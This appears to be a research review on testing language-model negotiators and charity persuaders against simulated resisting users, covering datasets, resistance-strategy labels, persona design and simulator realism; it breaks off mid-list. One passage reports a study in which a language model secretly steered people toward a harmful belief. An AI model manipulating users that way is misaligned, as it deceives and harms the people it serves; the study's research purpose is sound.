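# Testing language-model negotiators and persuaders against simulated users who resist

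## Conversations in which the user wants something else

Non-collaborative dialogue is conversation between two sides whose interests conflict, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a price, or a fundraiser and a potential donor who doesn't want to give. Researchers have begun to put language models on one side of these conversations, and they need a way to test how the models handle users who resist. Two short exchanges illustrate this kind of dialogue.

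*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) includes a sample negotiation between two people, taken from a large collection of such dialogues. The seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275, and the buyer has a private target of $192. The buyer asks about scratches, says the price is a little high for a set of that age, and offers $150. The seller says that is too low and proposes $245 with free delivery. The buyer counters with $225, delivered, and they agree.

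*Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes an exchange in which an agent seeks a donation to the charity Save the Children from a user played by a language model. The agent asks whether the user has heard of the charity. The user says that they have not, that it is none of their business, and that other people are richer. When the agent explains that the charity protects children from harm, the user replies that they have children of their own to support. The agent then assures the user that the charity is open about its finances, which the user had not asked about.

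In both negotiation and persuasion, the user and the system want different outcomes. *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2019) calls such tasks non-collaborative, in contrast to collaborative tasks, such as reserving a restaurant table or looking up a bus timetable, where the user and the system work towards the same goal. *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) narrows the definition to conversations in which the two sides have conflicting interests but are still trying to reach an agreement.

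The television negotiation shows how both halves can be true at once. He and colleagues score a deal linearly. The buyer gets 1 at the buyer's target price, the seller gets 1 at the listing price, and both get 0 at the midpoint, here $233.50. At $225 the buyer scores about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2, so one side's gain is the other's loss. But if the talks collapse, both score −1. A request for a donation is more one-sided, because a user who refuses loses nothing. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) point out that negotiation seeks agreement from both sides, while persuasion aims to change one particular person's attitude and decision.

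Work on bargaining and persuasion reserves the word "non-collaborative" for conflicts of interest. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies it to users who are hard to serve, such as those who lose their temper when a train booking fails, wander off into holiday plans, or type only "Book train, 2". These users still want the ticket booked, as the agent does, and they are designed to eventually give the agent every piece of information it needs. A seller, in contrast, doesn't intend to reveal their lowest price. People can also disagree while collaborating. *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* (1995) describes partners who argue over a plan but still count as collaborators, because each will adopt the other's belief if the evidence is convincing.

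### Two tasks and the people who first did them

Zhang and colleagues test agents on two tasks, each based on a set of conversations between people. In the price negotiation task, the agent is the buyer of a second-hand item. The items come from CraigslistBargain, which He and colleagues built from 1,402 advertisements on Craigslist, a classified-ads website, for things like furniture, cars, bikes and phones. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play buyers and sellers. Both players saw the advertisement and the listing price, but only the buyer saw a target price, set at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the listing price (the television's $192 target uses the 0.7 multiple). The pair then chatted in turns. Either could make a formal offer at any point for the other to accept or reject, and either could quit, which ended the chat with no deal.

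That produced 6,682 conversations of about nine turns each. He and colleagues encouraged the workers to embellish. One buyer cited a sick mother, and another player wanted a couple of movies included with a DVD player. But the researchers had assigned the prices, and no goods changed hands.

In the charity persuasion task, the agent asks for a donation to Save the Children. The original study used human participants and real money. Wang and colleagues recruited 1,285 people, again on Mechanical Turk, for 1,017 conversations and randomly assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee. Persuaders got tips on how to persuade, with example sentences, while persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Each person had to complete at least ten turns, and the researchers encouraged the pair to continue until they agreed. Afterwards, both privately entered how much of their pay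 for the task they wanted to donate, up to all of it. In total, 545 persuadees (54%) donated something.

Among the conversations that Wang and colleagues annotated in detail, 236 persuadees agreed to donate during the chat. In the private box afterward, 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. A test that records only whether the user agrees would count all 236 as successes.

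### Standing in for the user

A user simulator is a language model instructed to play the user. Its prompt gives the item the user is selling and its price, or the charity that will come up, along with the conversation so far, and asks for the user's next line. Researchers use simulators because people are "expensive, slow, and hard to standardize" (Chen, 2026, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*). Comparing six agents against 300 users on two tasks takes 3,600 conversations. When Zhang and colleagues used people as a check, they collected only 50 conversations for each of three agents.

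A simulator can also give every agent the same seller and the same bicycle, whereas a person who has already haggled over the bicycle will remember it. The conversations still won't be identical, since a language model's replies vary from run to run. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, argue that an evaluation needs repeated runs anyway, because different user replies take the agent down different paths, and an agent that succeeds only occasionally on the same task should not be deployed. That much repetition would probably be impractical with paid volunteers.

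A language model playing the user tends to be a soft opponent. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) attribute this to developers training chat models to be helpful assistants, which leaves them clear, thorough and obliging even when prompted to play the customer. When they trained models on the users' half of real conversations, those built from a raw language model matched human text better than those built from one already tuned to follow instructions. They also found that better assistants made worse user simulators. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% on coding and maths problems when a prompted chat model played the user, but 57.4% when their purpose-built user model did.

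Comparisons between simulated users and people on customer-service tasks give similar results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in a benchmark that normally uses a simulator, compared them with 31 simulators, and concluded that the simulators were an "easy mode" for the agent. Part of the difference is politeness. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of people's.

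In those tasks the customer and the agent are on the same side, so extra politeness may do limited damage. Chen studied sales, using records of 2,790 chats between a language-model sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, including who eventually paid. He gave a simulator the real conversation up to some point, asked for the customer's next line, and compared it with what the customer had written. Among customers who never bought, resistance appeared in 25.1% of the real replies and 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it was allowed to be bored or impatient made its replies cooler on average, but much of the error moved to customers who did buy, whose simulated replies were now too cool.

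Assistant training can't be the whole explanation, because the problem is older than chat assistants. In 2018 He and colleagues trained a bargaining agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for each outcome) against a simulated partner that had learned from human bargaining. The partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, so the agent learned to name its price and refuse to budge. People found this infuriating, and the share of their chats with the agent that ended in a deal fell from 84% before this training to 22% after it.

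*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used logged ChatGPT conversations to compare how often real and simulated users disputed what the assistant had just told them. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time when the assistant had challenged their view and 8.2% when it had endorsed it. A simulator running on a GPT-6 model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant's position was correct, and even attacked the opinion it was supposed to hold. Two larger Claude models responded to challenges much as people do, though they argued more overall, and a smaller one argued somewhat less. Current models therefore can't all be described as too agreeable. The conversations were ordinary chats, not sales or bargaining, but the results show that a simulator can argue often and still do so at the wrong moments.

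### Choosing the move before the words

On the agent's side, much of the research concerns the strategy planner, a component that picks the next conversational move before the language model words it. The idea goes back at least to He and colleagues, whose agent settled on a move like "propose a price of $150" before producing a sentence, so they could change how it bargained without making its sentences ungrammatical. Later planners choose from a fixed menu. For charity persuasion, Zhang and colleagues use ten moves that Wang and colleagues had identified in human conversations, including an appeal to emotion, a personal story, and a small request that prepares the way for a larger one. If the user says they have children to support, an agent with only a plain prompt gives the language model the conversation and its task instructions, then sends the user the output. An agent with a trained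 planner first runs the conversation through a much smaller model, which might select the personal story. The agent then adds a one-sentence instruction for that move to the large model's prompt, and the large model writes the reply. Researchers can train the small model without changing the large one. Choosing the move is hard because, as Deng and colleagues note in *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2023), the system has to reason about strategy and build some trust as well as sort the user's remarks into known intents, the usual method in booking systems.

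### The protocol in outline

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether agents, with or without a planner, adjust to the particular person they are talking to. One cooperative simulated user isn't enough to test this, so their five-step protocol uses many who differ from each other. They expected a language model to resist little unless prompted, so they instructed the simulated users to resist.

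1. Write the personas. GPT-4 combines one of five personality traits with one of four decision-making styles, which gives 20 types of user, and turns these into 300 short character descriptions.
2. Add resisting strategies. Each description goes into a prompt for GPT-3.5, along with a list of recognised ways to fend off persuasion, such as doubting the source or stalling.
3. Run the conversations. The agent plays the buyer or the persuader and the simulator plays the seller or the persuadee, with background details from the test portions of the two human datasets. They alternate for at most ten rounds.
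4. Judge the outcomes. In bargaining, a separate copy of GPT-3.5 acts as the judge model and answers whether the two sides have reached a deal. In the charity task the simulated user has to answer whether it would donate. A yes ends the conversation, and there is no private text box afterwards.
5. Compare the agents by persona. The researchers group the conversations by the simulated user's trait and decision-making style and set the agents side by side within each group, on how often they succeed, how long they take and, in bargaining, what price they get. An agent that does well only with easygoing characters can look perfectly good on the overall average.

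## The ways people resist persuasion

The list of resisting strategies that Zhang and colleagues give to their simulated users comes from a review of research in psychology and marketing, much of it about advertising. Two teams of language researchers turned the list into labels for classifying messages that people had typed to each other, and Zhang and colleagues turned those labels into instructions for a language model. The instructions suit a simulated donor fairly well but a simulated seller less well, because parts of them describe what buyers do.

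### Four kinds of resistance

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, sorted the ways people fend off persuasion into four groups.

- Avoidance means keeping away from the message, for instance by changing channels during the adverts or crossing the street to dodge a salesperson.
- Contesting means arguing with the message, doubting its source, or objecting to the persuader's tactics.
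- Biased processing means taking the message in without letting it change anything. When committed supporters of Bill Clinton heard about the Lewinsky affair, they began to attach less weight to honesty in a politician and more to intelligence. A smoker may accept that smoking causes cancer but reason that it doesn't run in the family.
- Empowerment means strengthening one's own position and leaving the message alone. People go over the reasons they already have (attitude bolstering), think of others who agree with them (social validation), or remind themselves that nothing will change their mind (self-assertion).

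Avoidance happens before the message arrives, and the other three strategies happen during or after it. Fransen and colleagues also proposed three motives: protecting one's freedom, reluctance to change, and fear of being deceived. For example, they expected people who fear deception to contest, and people reluctant to change to bolster their views or process the message selectively. They called these ideas preliminary and knew of no research testing which motives lead to which strategies.

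They had found only one study that compared how likely people are to use the various strategies, by Julia Zuwerink Jacks and Kimberly Cameron (2003). Participants said they would be most likely to bolster their own attitude or argue back, and least likely to attack the source, but in practice attacks on the source were common too. Arguing back worked best. Bolstering was popular but didn't predict successful resistance.

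### From private thoughts to labels

Much of this resistance is silent. A smoker may decide that a warning applies to other people without telling anyone, and a chat log records only what someone typed. To apply the framework to conversations, researchers therefore had to decide which remarks indicated which strategy.

*Understanding User Resistance Strategies in Persuasive Conversations* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2020) classifies how people resisted persuasion in the charity conversations that Wang and colleagues had collected. The original labels put every negative reaction to persuasion into a single category. Two annotators trained in persuasion theory sorted 447 such utterances, from 166 of the 1,017 conversations, by resistance strategy. Four strategies covered nearly all of them: avoidance (127), weighting attributes (116), self-assertion (114) and contesting the content (84). Attitude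 bolstering appeared five times. One persuadee contested the persuader's tactics, remarking that "pushiness does not make for a good salesperson."

Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, reworked the framework into seven strategies that could be used to label both charity and bargaining conversations. They split contesting into attacks on the source, counterarguments, and requests for information, which they regard as a mild form of contesting because a sceptical person may ask questions to check up on the persuader. They merged attitude bolstering and biased processing into "personal choice". They dropped social validation, since two strangers chatting in private have no like-minded friends to call on. They changed avoidance to "hesitance", or putting off a commitment, because participants in these tasks are there to have the conversation. They also added "self-pity", which the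 2015 framework lacks.

| Strategy | Charity persuasion | Price negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Source derogation | Doubts the charity: "My money probably won't go to the right place" | Criticises the item or the person on the other side: are these jeans new, or somebody's worn-out old pair? |
| Counterargument | Says that giving is someone else's responsibility, or rebuts a claim: "There are other people who are richer" | Gives a factual reason for or against a claim: "It may be old, but it runs great" |
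| Personal choice | States a preference that saves face: "I prefer to volunteer my time" | Disagrees for a personal reason, or agrees on a condition: $300, "if you throw in that printer too" |
| Information inquiry | Asks for facts, to check or to stall: "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" | Asks about the item: does it still fit in a pocket with the case on? |
| Self-pity | Gives a self-centred reason for not donating: "I have my own children" | Tries to win sympathy: "I only have $130 in my budget this month" |
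| Hesitance | Is unsure, or promises to donate later: "I might have to wait until my check arrives" | Stalls so that the other side can improve its offer: "would you be willing to take $50 for it?" |
| Self-assertion | Refuses without giving a reason: "Not today" | Makes or rejects a claim with an air of finality: "That is way too little" |

An eighth label, "not a strategy", covers greetings, small talk, compliments and agreement.

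Some of the names for these forms of resistance no longer mean what they did in psychology. Self-assertion originally meant a person's inner confidence that nothing would persuade them. The label is now applied to refusals such as "Not today", though the person who typed it may have been confident, short of money or in a hurry.

The two labelling schemes don't match either. When one persuadee asked how anyone could know that the donations weren't buying "another yacht for an executive," Tian and colleagues labelled the question as weighting attributes, though by the table's definitions it looks like source derogation. They labelled "This is all I can afford" as self-assertion, though it probably fits the table's definition of self-pity. They found nobody in the dataset who contested the source, while Dutt and colleagues found this in about 2% of persuadees' utterances. A strategy's name alone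 is therefore a poor guide for comparing the two studies' results.

In bargaining, the labels mostly describe ordinary haggling. In one conversation that Dutt and colleagues reproduce, a buyer offers $56 for a phone if they can collect it that day, and the seller proposes $65 with delivery. Both offers are labelled personal choice. The buyer then asks for $60, saying that is about all they have, which is labelled self-pity, and the seller agrees. The two are working out a price rather than resisting in the way the smoker is.

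### Labelling 1,330 conversations

Dutt and colleagues labelled 530 charity conversations and 800 bargaining ones. For the bargaining set, three of the researchers separately labelled the same five conversations, measured their agreement, discussed their differences, revised a flowchart of rules and started again on a new batch. They replaced any batch that was too simple or contained few strategies. After five rounds and 24 conversations, their agreement reached 0.790 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four researchers did the same with the charity set and reached 0.787 after four rounds and 12 conversations.

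The annotators then divided the remaining conversations, so that a single person labelled each one. Agreement of 0.79 is respectable for judgements like these, but it was measured on 36 of more than 1,300 conversations, after the annotators had just spent several rounds settling their differences.

They also trained a classifier to assign one of the eight labels to an utterance, given the conversation before it. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines the share of a label's cases that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label, then averages over all the labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. The classifier reached 0.558 on charity conversations and 0.662 on bargaining. Most of its errors were resisting strategies that it labelled as "not a strategy". In bargaining it also tended to mistake hesitance for a request for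 information, because people often phrase a low offer as a question. Using it to count strategies in simulated conversations would therefore give a rough figure, probably one that was too low.

### How often people resist

The labels show how much of each side's talk was resistance. The figures are percentages of utterances.

| Strategy | Persuadee | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a strategy | 81.56 | 70.09 | 38.30 |
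| Hesitance | 1.76 | 9.14 | 15.78 |
| Personal choice | 2.52 | 8.49 | 9.43 |
| Counterargument | 2.28 | 6.06 | 3.74 |
| Self-assertion | 0.94 | 5.05 | 2.20 |
| Source derogation | 2.16 | 0.44 | 7.61 |
| Information inquiry | 7.19 | 0.38 | 18.27 |
| Self-pity | 1.58 | 0.34 | 4.66 |

About 82% of what persuadees typed and 70% of what sellers typed contained no resisting strategy. Dutt and colleagues point out that persuadees didn't know a request for money was coming, and that some were glad to donate and never resisted. Buyers and sellers, by contrast, had instructions to negotiate.

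Counting requests for information as resistance makes buyers look like the most resistant group by far. These requests are the largest item in the buyers' column, but anyone would ask questions before buying a used phone. Dutt and colleagues say explicitly that asking for information is not a resisting strategy in bargaining, and they kept the label only so that the two tasks could be compared. Without it, buyers resisted in about 43% of their utterances and sellers in just under 30%.

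These rates depend heavily on what a researcher counts as resistance. Both teams used the same collection of charity conversations. Tian and colleagues labelled 447 resisting utterances, fewer than one for every two conversations. Charity conversations in the later study averaged 36 utterances. If persuadees typed half of them, the table implies about three resisting utterances per conversation, or two without the requests for information.

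### Which strategies went with which outcomes

Of the 166 charity conversations in which Tian and colleagues found resistance, 37 (22%) ended in a donation, compared with about 60% of the other 851. Among the four common strategies, self-assertion had the lowest donation rate (13 of 82 conversations) and weighting attributes had the highest (21 of 79). Tian and colleagues suggest that a persuader can answer a specific worry, for instance with the charity's financial statements, but has little to offer someone who has simply said no. That is plausible, but the two strategies differ by only eight donations.

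Dutt and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the frequency of each resistance strategy related to the odds of refusal. Self-assertion had the largest coefficient (0.843), and requests for information had a coefficient of 0.180. If these coefficients are per utterance, each additional utterance multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.3 for self-assertion and 1.2 for requests for information. No other strategy had a statistically significant association with refusal.

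In the charity task, self-assertion means an explicit refusal to donate, so the finding that it predicts refusal is close to circular. The result for questions is more interesting. Dutt and colleagues suggest that someone who asks where the money will go may be preparing a later objection, such as a preference for helping children in their own country. An agent that treats every question as a sign of interest could misjudge such a person.

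For bargaining, they counted a seller as successful if the final price was above the median, with prices measured by where they fell between the buyer's target and the listing price. Sellers who used more counterarguments tended to get better prices (0.429), and no other seller strategy was clearly linked to success. Buyers who asserted themselves ("That is way too little") tended to get lower prices (−0.576), while buyers who hesitated ("would you be willing to take $50?") tended to pay more (0.328). These are correlations, and a buyer may well sound firm because the seller is already wavering.

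Dutt and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome of a conversation from the sequence of strategies each side used. In the charity task, the persuadee's strategies predicted the outcome slightly better than the persuader's (macro-F1 of 0.618 against 0.588), and combining the two raised the score to 0.646. With two possible outcomes, guessing scores about 0.5, so none of these predictions is strong. In bargaining, predictions from the buyer's strategies scored 0.618, and those from the seller's scored 0.462, which is no better than guessing.

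If these results also hold for simulated users, an unrealistic persuadee could distort the charity scores more than an unrealistic seller distorts the bargaining scores. The evidence is weak, since the charity gap is only 0.03.

### From labels to a menu

Zhang and colleagues put the seven strategies into the simulated user's prompt, with definitions worded almost identically to those of Dutt and colleagues. The simulated seller can choose any of the seven or "Others", which the prompt defines as not explicitly foiling the negotiation. The simulated persuadee has the same eight options, reworded for charity, plus a ninth, "Donate". The simulated user's persona is supposed to guide which option it picks.

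The labels were built to describe existing conversations, in which "not a strategy" was by far the most common label. If a simulator uses the labels as options to choose from, seven of the seller's eight options are forms of resistance. A simulator that picked every option equally often would resist in 88% of its turns as a seller, compared with 30% for real sellers, and in 78% of its turns as a persuadee, compared with 18% for real persuadees.

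A language model needn't choose evenly from the menu, and there are reasons to accept some excess resistance. Simulated users tend to be too soft when nobody tells them to resist, as Chen found with the matchmaking customers, so a menu weighted towards resistance may partly offset this. A higher share of resistance would also be natural in the simulated conversations because they stop after ten rounds of one short sentence each, whereas the real charity conversations had room for greetings and small talk. But the menu doesn't specify how often people do any of these things, so the model would produce a realistic mix largely by luck.

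*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) studied shorter conversations, in which people asked for advice from a language model that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For 238 of them, the interface pointed out the manipulative tactics as they appeared. The researchers classified the 1,927 messages these people sent, about eight each. People went along with the conversation in 40.5% of the messages, disputed the content in 28.4%, and tried to change how the model was answering in 24.0%, for example by asking for specifics or for the other side of the argument. They challenged the model's motives in only 4.6%.

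The participants had come for advice, so the setting differed from bargaining or fundraising. But the warnings should, if anything, have made them more combative than ordinary users, and two in five of their messages still offered no resistance. Some of the messages counted as pushback, such as those asking the model to name particular stocks, barely resisted.

For the seller, the choice of strategies is a bigger problem than the amount of resistance. In the menu's first entry, the seller "attacks the other party or questions the item." Buyers question the item to lower the price, but a seller who does so is criticizing their own goods. Real sellers used this category in 0.44% of their utterances, or about 20 utterances in 800 conversations, and some of those were presumably attacks on the buyer. The menu also includes information inquiry (0.38%) and self-pity (0.34%). Together, these three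 entries make up nearly half of the resisting options but only 1.2% of real sellers' utterances.

A simulated seller who asks when the buyer can collect the bicycle is just arranging a sale. That question fits the prompt's name for its list, "response strategies", but Zhang and colleagues present the same list as the source of their users' non-collaborative behaviour.

Most of what a seller normally does has to go under "Others". In the conversation about the phone, the seller advertises it, explains why they no longer need it, says the price is negotiable, proposes $65 and accepts $60. Only the $65 offer has a strategy label. Unlike the simulated persuadee, the simulated seller has no explicit option to say yes, so it must agree using either "Others" or the conditional half of "personal choice".

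All the agents in a comparison face the same menu, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them. But it makes the success rates hard to interpret as estimates of how an agent would do with real sellers, and it could reward an agent for coping with behaviour that real sellers almost never show. A better menu for sellers would keep hesitance, personal choice, counterarguments and self-assertion, which cover nearly all of their recorded resistance, and add ordinary responses such as answering a question or accepting an offer.

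Researchers were still using simulated users of this kind in 2026. In *METRO*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on 200 resisting personas per task. *UP-NRPA* (2026), which introduces a new strategy planner, reproduces the table of strategies and both menus unchanged, including the instruction that lets a seller question the item they are selling.

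## Giving each simulated user a personality

All 300 simulated users in a task draw on the same set of resisting strategies. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them by putting a persona near the top of each user's prompt. If the personas don't change how the simulated users behave, an agent's success with all 300 doesn't show that it can cope with different kinds of people.

### From two labels to a character

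To create the personas, Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4 a list of personality traits and a list of decision-making styles, and ask it for fictional users with one of each. The traits are the Big Five, which psychologists use most often to describe personality: openness (curiosity about new things), conscientiousness (being organised and reliable), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and changeable moods). The four decision-making styles are directive, analytical, conceptual and behavioral. That gives 20 combinations, and the researchers make sure that the traits and styles come up equally often.

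GPT-4 then turns the pairs into 300 descriptions, about 15 per pair. The prompt includes a sample to imitate, which adds an age, sex and job to the labels. It describes a 28-year-old woman who develops software. She is open to experience, meaning curious, imaginative and willing to try new things, and her decision-making style is analytical, so she considers all the available information before she chooses.

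The simulated user's prompt instructs GPT-3.5 to follow the finished description strictly. It also lets a seller change their target price to suit the persona, and makes a persuadee's willingness to donate depend on the persona. The persona therefore governs both how stubborn a user is and how they resist. The prompt doesn't connect traits to strategies, so GPT-3.5 has to rely on what its training text contained about, for example, analytical people. The software developer might ask how much of her donation reaches the children, and give once she has a good answer.

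Zhang and colleagues print the openings of two charity conversations. In one, a persuadee with the openness label asks to hear more, then asks what percentage of the money goes to the children and doubts that a donation would reach the right place. In the other, the persuadee described earlier, who has children of their own to support, has the neuroticism label. Most of these remarks match, almost word for word, the examples that Dutt and colleagues gave when they defined the strategies, so they are weak evidence of what the personas contributed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each persona used each strategy, which would be a direct test.

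### Traits are scales, not types

Psychologists treat the Big Five personality traits as scales, and everyone has a position on all five. *Words or Deeds?* (2026), a study of people playing games with an AI agent, used a standard questionnaire that scores each trait from 1 to 5. Its 42 participants averaged 3.76 for agreeableness, 3.47 for openness, 3.13 for conscientiousness, 3.10 for extraversion and 2.95 for neuroticism. A real seller might be anxious, friendly and badly organised at once. A persona labelled only "neuroticism" leaves the other four traits unspecified, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 may fill them in differently each time.

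The labels also seem to stand only for the high end of each scale, as openness does in the sample. If so, the scheme has no label for a disagreeable person, which is a strange gap in a test of resistance. Allowing just a high and a low level of each trait would give 32 personality profiles, or 128 when combined with the four decision-making styles.

Other simulations treat the traits as scales. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), which simulates price bargaining, describes each agent in the prompt with adjectives from either end of a trait, used alone or with "a bit" or "very" in front. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues used six such levels for each of the five traits, which allows 7,776 profiles, and drew theirs from the scores of real people. Profiles for the charity task could be drawn from real scores in a similar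 way, because Wang and colleagues had their participants fill in personality questionnaires before the conversations.

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose two continuous scales for simulated negotiators, warmth and dominance, because theories of negotiation are largely about balancing concern for the other side with concern for oneself. A researcher could set both to 50 out of 100 and vary them from there. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may change behaviour by a different amount than raising it from 70 to 80.

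Zhang and colleagues probably cite the wrong source for their four decision-making styles. They cite a 1995 paper by Susanne Scott and Reginald Bruce, whose questionnaire is known for measuring rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous styles. The four names in the prompt match an older scheme for managers by Alan Rowe and Richard Mason. In that scheme, roughly, directive people want quick results, analytical people want data, conceptual people look at the broad picture, and behavioral people attend to how others feel.

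A wrong citation doesn't invalidate the test by itself, since GPT-4 receives only the four words. But "behavioral" is hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't know the scheme, and research on Scott and Bruce's questionnaire can't justify these groups. The two lists also overlap, because someone who attends to how others feel sounds a lot like someone agreeable.

### Fifteen versions of the same user

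Suppose GPT-4 writes two personas from the pair "openness, analytical", a 28-year-old software developer and a 45-year-old teacher. If GPT-3.5 haggles the same way when playing both, the test has in effect simulated the same user twice.

A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent users as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of users, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. Here *n* is 300 and *m* is 15. If the combination makes no difference to the result (ρ = 0), the test has 300 independent users. At ρ = 0.1 it has the equivalent of 125, at ρ = 0.5 about 38, and at ρ = 1 only 20. The correction applies when a researcher wants to generalise to kinds of people outside the 20 combinations, which is presumably the reason for having diverse users.

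The more the traits and styles affect how simulated users behave, the higher ρ is and the fewer independent users the test has. With a high ρ, the effective number is closer to 20 than 300. Zhang and colleagues don't report ρ, though anyone with the conversation logs could calculate it. To find out whether the invented ages and jobs add anything, one could run a single description 15 times and see whether the results vary less than they do across 15 descriptions of the same combination.

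### Does a prompted personality change how a model bargains?

A model can describe itself as agreeable without acting that way. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models an agreeable persona, and the models scored much higher for agreeableness on a personality questionnaire. The researchers also asked the models about moral dilemmas, then asked again after stating a user's contrary opinion. The persona made almost no difference to whether the models changed their answers to conform (an estimated effect of 0.03, well within chance). *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes self-description from behavior, and derives its traits only from records of what agents did.

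Bargaining gives a different result, at least for agreeableness. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over consumer products, with the same personality prompt for buyer and seller. The disagreeable prompt began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". Because this wording might provoke hostility, the researchers also tried a milder version that called the agent direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, with 100 negotiations per cell.

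| Model | No personality | Very agreeable | Very disagreeable | Milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 71 | 1 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 26 | 0 | 7 |

(Elsewhere in the paper the figure for Claude with no personality is 40%, which doesn't affect the pattern.)

These effects are large and go beyond tone. But telling an agent to be "uncooperative" is close to telling it not to make a deal, so Keluskar and colleagues compared the disagreeable agents with agents told outright never to accept. The disagreeable GPT-4o agents haggled before declining to make a deal. They moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, nearly as often as agents with no personality (95%) and more often than those told never to accept (63%).

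A simulated user like that would be useless for comparing negotiators, since every agent would fail with it. The milder wording is more promising, because it made deals less common without ruling them out.

There is less evidence on the other traits. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, had models play a buyer who starts by demanding a full refund. By the end, highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of it, and highly open or extraverted buyers 20–25%. Disagreeable and highly neurotic buyers stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. The agreement rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations per personality, so only the biggest differences deserve much trust. When a language model rated the agents' personalities from their conversations, high and low versions of a trait were harder to tell apart in negotiation than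 in small talk.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether personality affects simulated negotiators as it affects people. They took 248 disputes over a sports jersey purchase that pairs of people had acted out online, and ran the same dispute between models given personality profiles. The two sides had to settle a refund, the removal of bad reviews and an apology, and each scored points according to its own priorities. None of the five personality traits predicted people's scores, but in all three models tested (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), more agreeable negotiators scored lower. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, but no model reproduced this effect.

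Two things may exaggerate the mismatch. Questionnaires measure people's traits with some error, which makes real effects harder to detect in people than in models, whose traits are assigned exactly. Kwon and colleagues also made the apology matter more or less to each model according to its agreeableness, which could have affected the scores directly. Even so, the models appear to act out the idea that agreeable negotiators give in, which is simpler than how people behave.

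Zhang and colleagues' personas may not have had the same effects. Their sample persona describes one trait in a mild sentence, whereas Keluskar and colleagues used seven strong adjectives, and GPT-3.5 is older than any of the models in these bargaining studies. Their results don't fit the pattern well either, since agents made fewer deals with sellers labelled agreeable than with those labelled open.

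### Variety is easier to get than realism

Almost any personality label will work if the aim is only to make simulated users differ. In *MADS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the Chinese company Baidu that generates practice conversations for sales agents. They gave simulated customers basic details such as age and occupation, plus either a zodiac sign or one of the 16 types from the popular Myers-Briggs personality test (MBTI). They prompted the model to act out the "commonly accepted" traits of, say, a Scorpio.

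To measure variety, they had a language model label the customer's attitude in every round as one of 16 states, running from refusal to acceptance. They counted how often each state followed each other state and, for each state, calculated the entropy of the next one, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next state. Entropy is zero when the same state always comes next and highest, at ln 16 (about 2.77), when all 16 are equally likely. The average across states was 1.30 with basic details alone, 1.76 with zodiac signs and 1.81 with MBTI types.

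The training text of a language model contains plenty about Scorpios, and Li and colleagues think this is why a single word is enough to produce a distinct character. Astrology doesn't predict how people behave, so the entropy figures can't be evidence of realism. A customer whose attitude changed at random would get the highest score. When the researchers added facts that insurers typically hold, such as customers' health and whether they had bought insurance before, to the zodiac version, entropy fell to 1.65. The customers may well have become more believable despite the lower score.

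The paper lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. A voice agent trained on the simulated conversations converted 2.24% of real customers, compared with 1.83% for the previous system, but the previous system had a different design, so the gain can't be credited to the personas.

Another approach is to take the variety from records of real users. A simulator could copy one person per transcript, which keeps that person's habits together but can't produce anyone the transcripts lack. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses the transcripts to shape a whole population instead. Its method works as a loop:

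1. A program lists some behaviours, starting with terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A language model proposes a group of personas with different behaviours switched on, and expands each into detailed instructions.
2. Simulated users with these instructions talk to an agent.
3. The researchers reduce the user's side of each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per turn, politeness and how often the user contradicts the agent.
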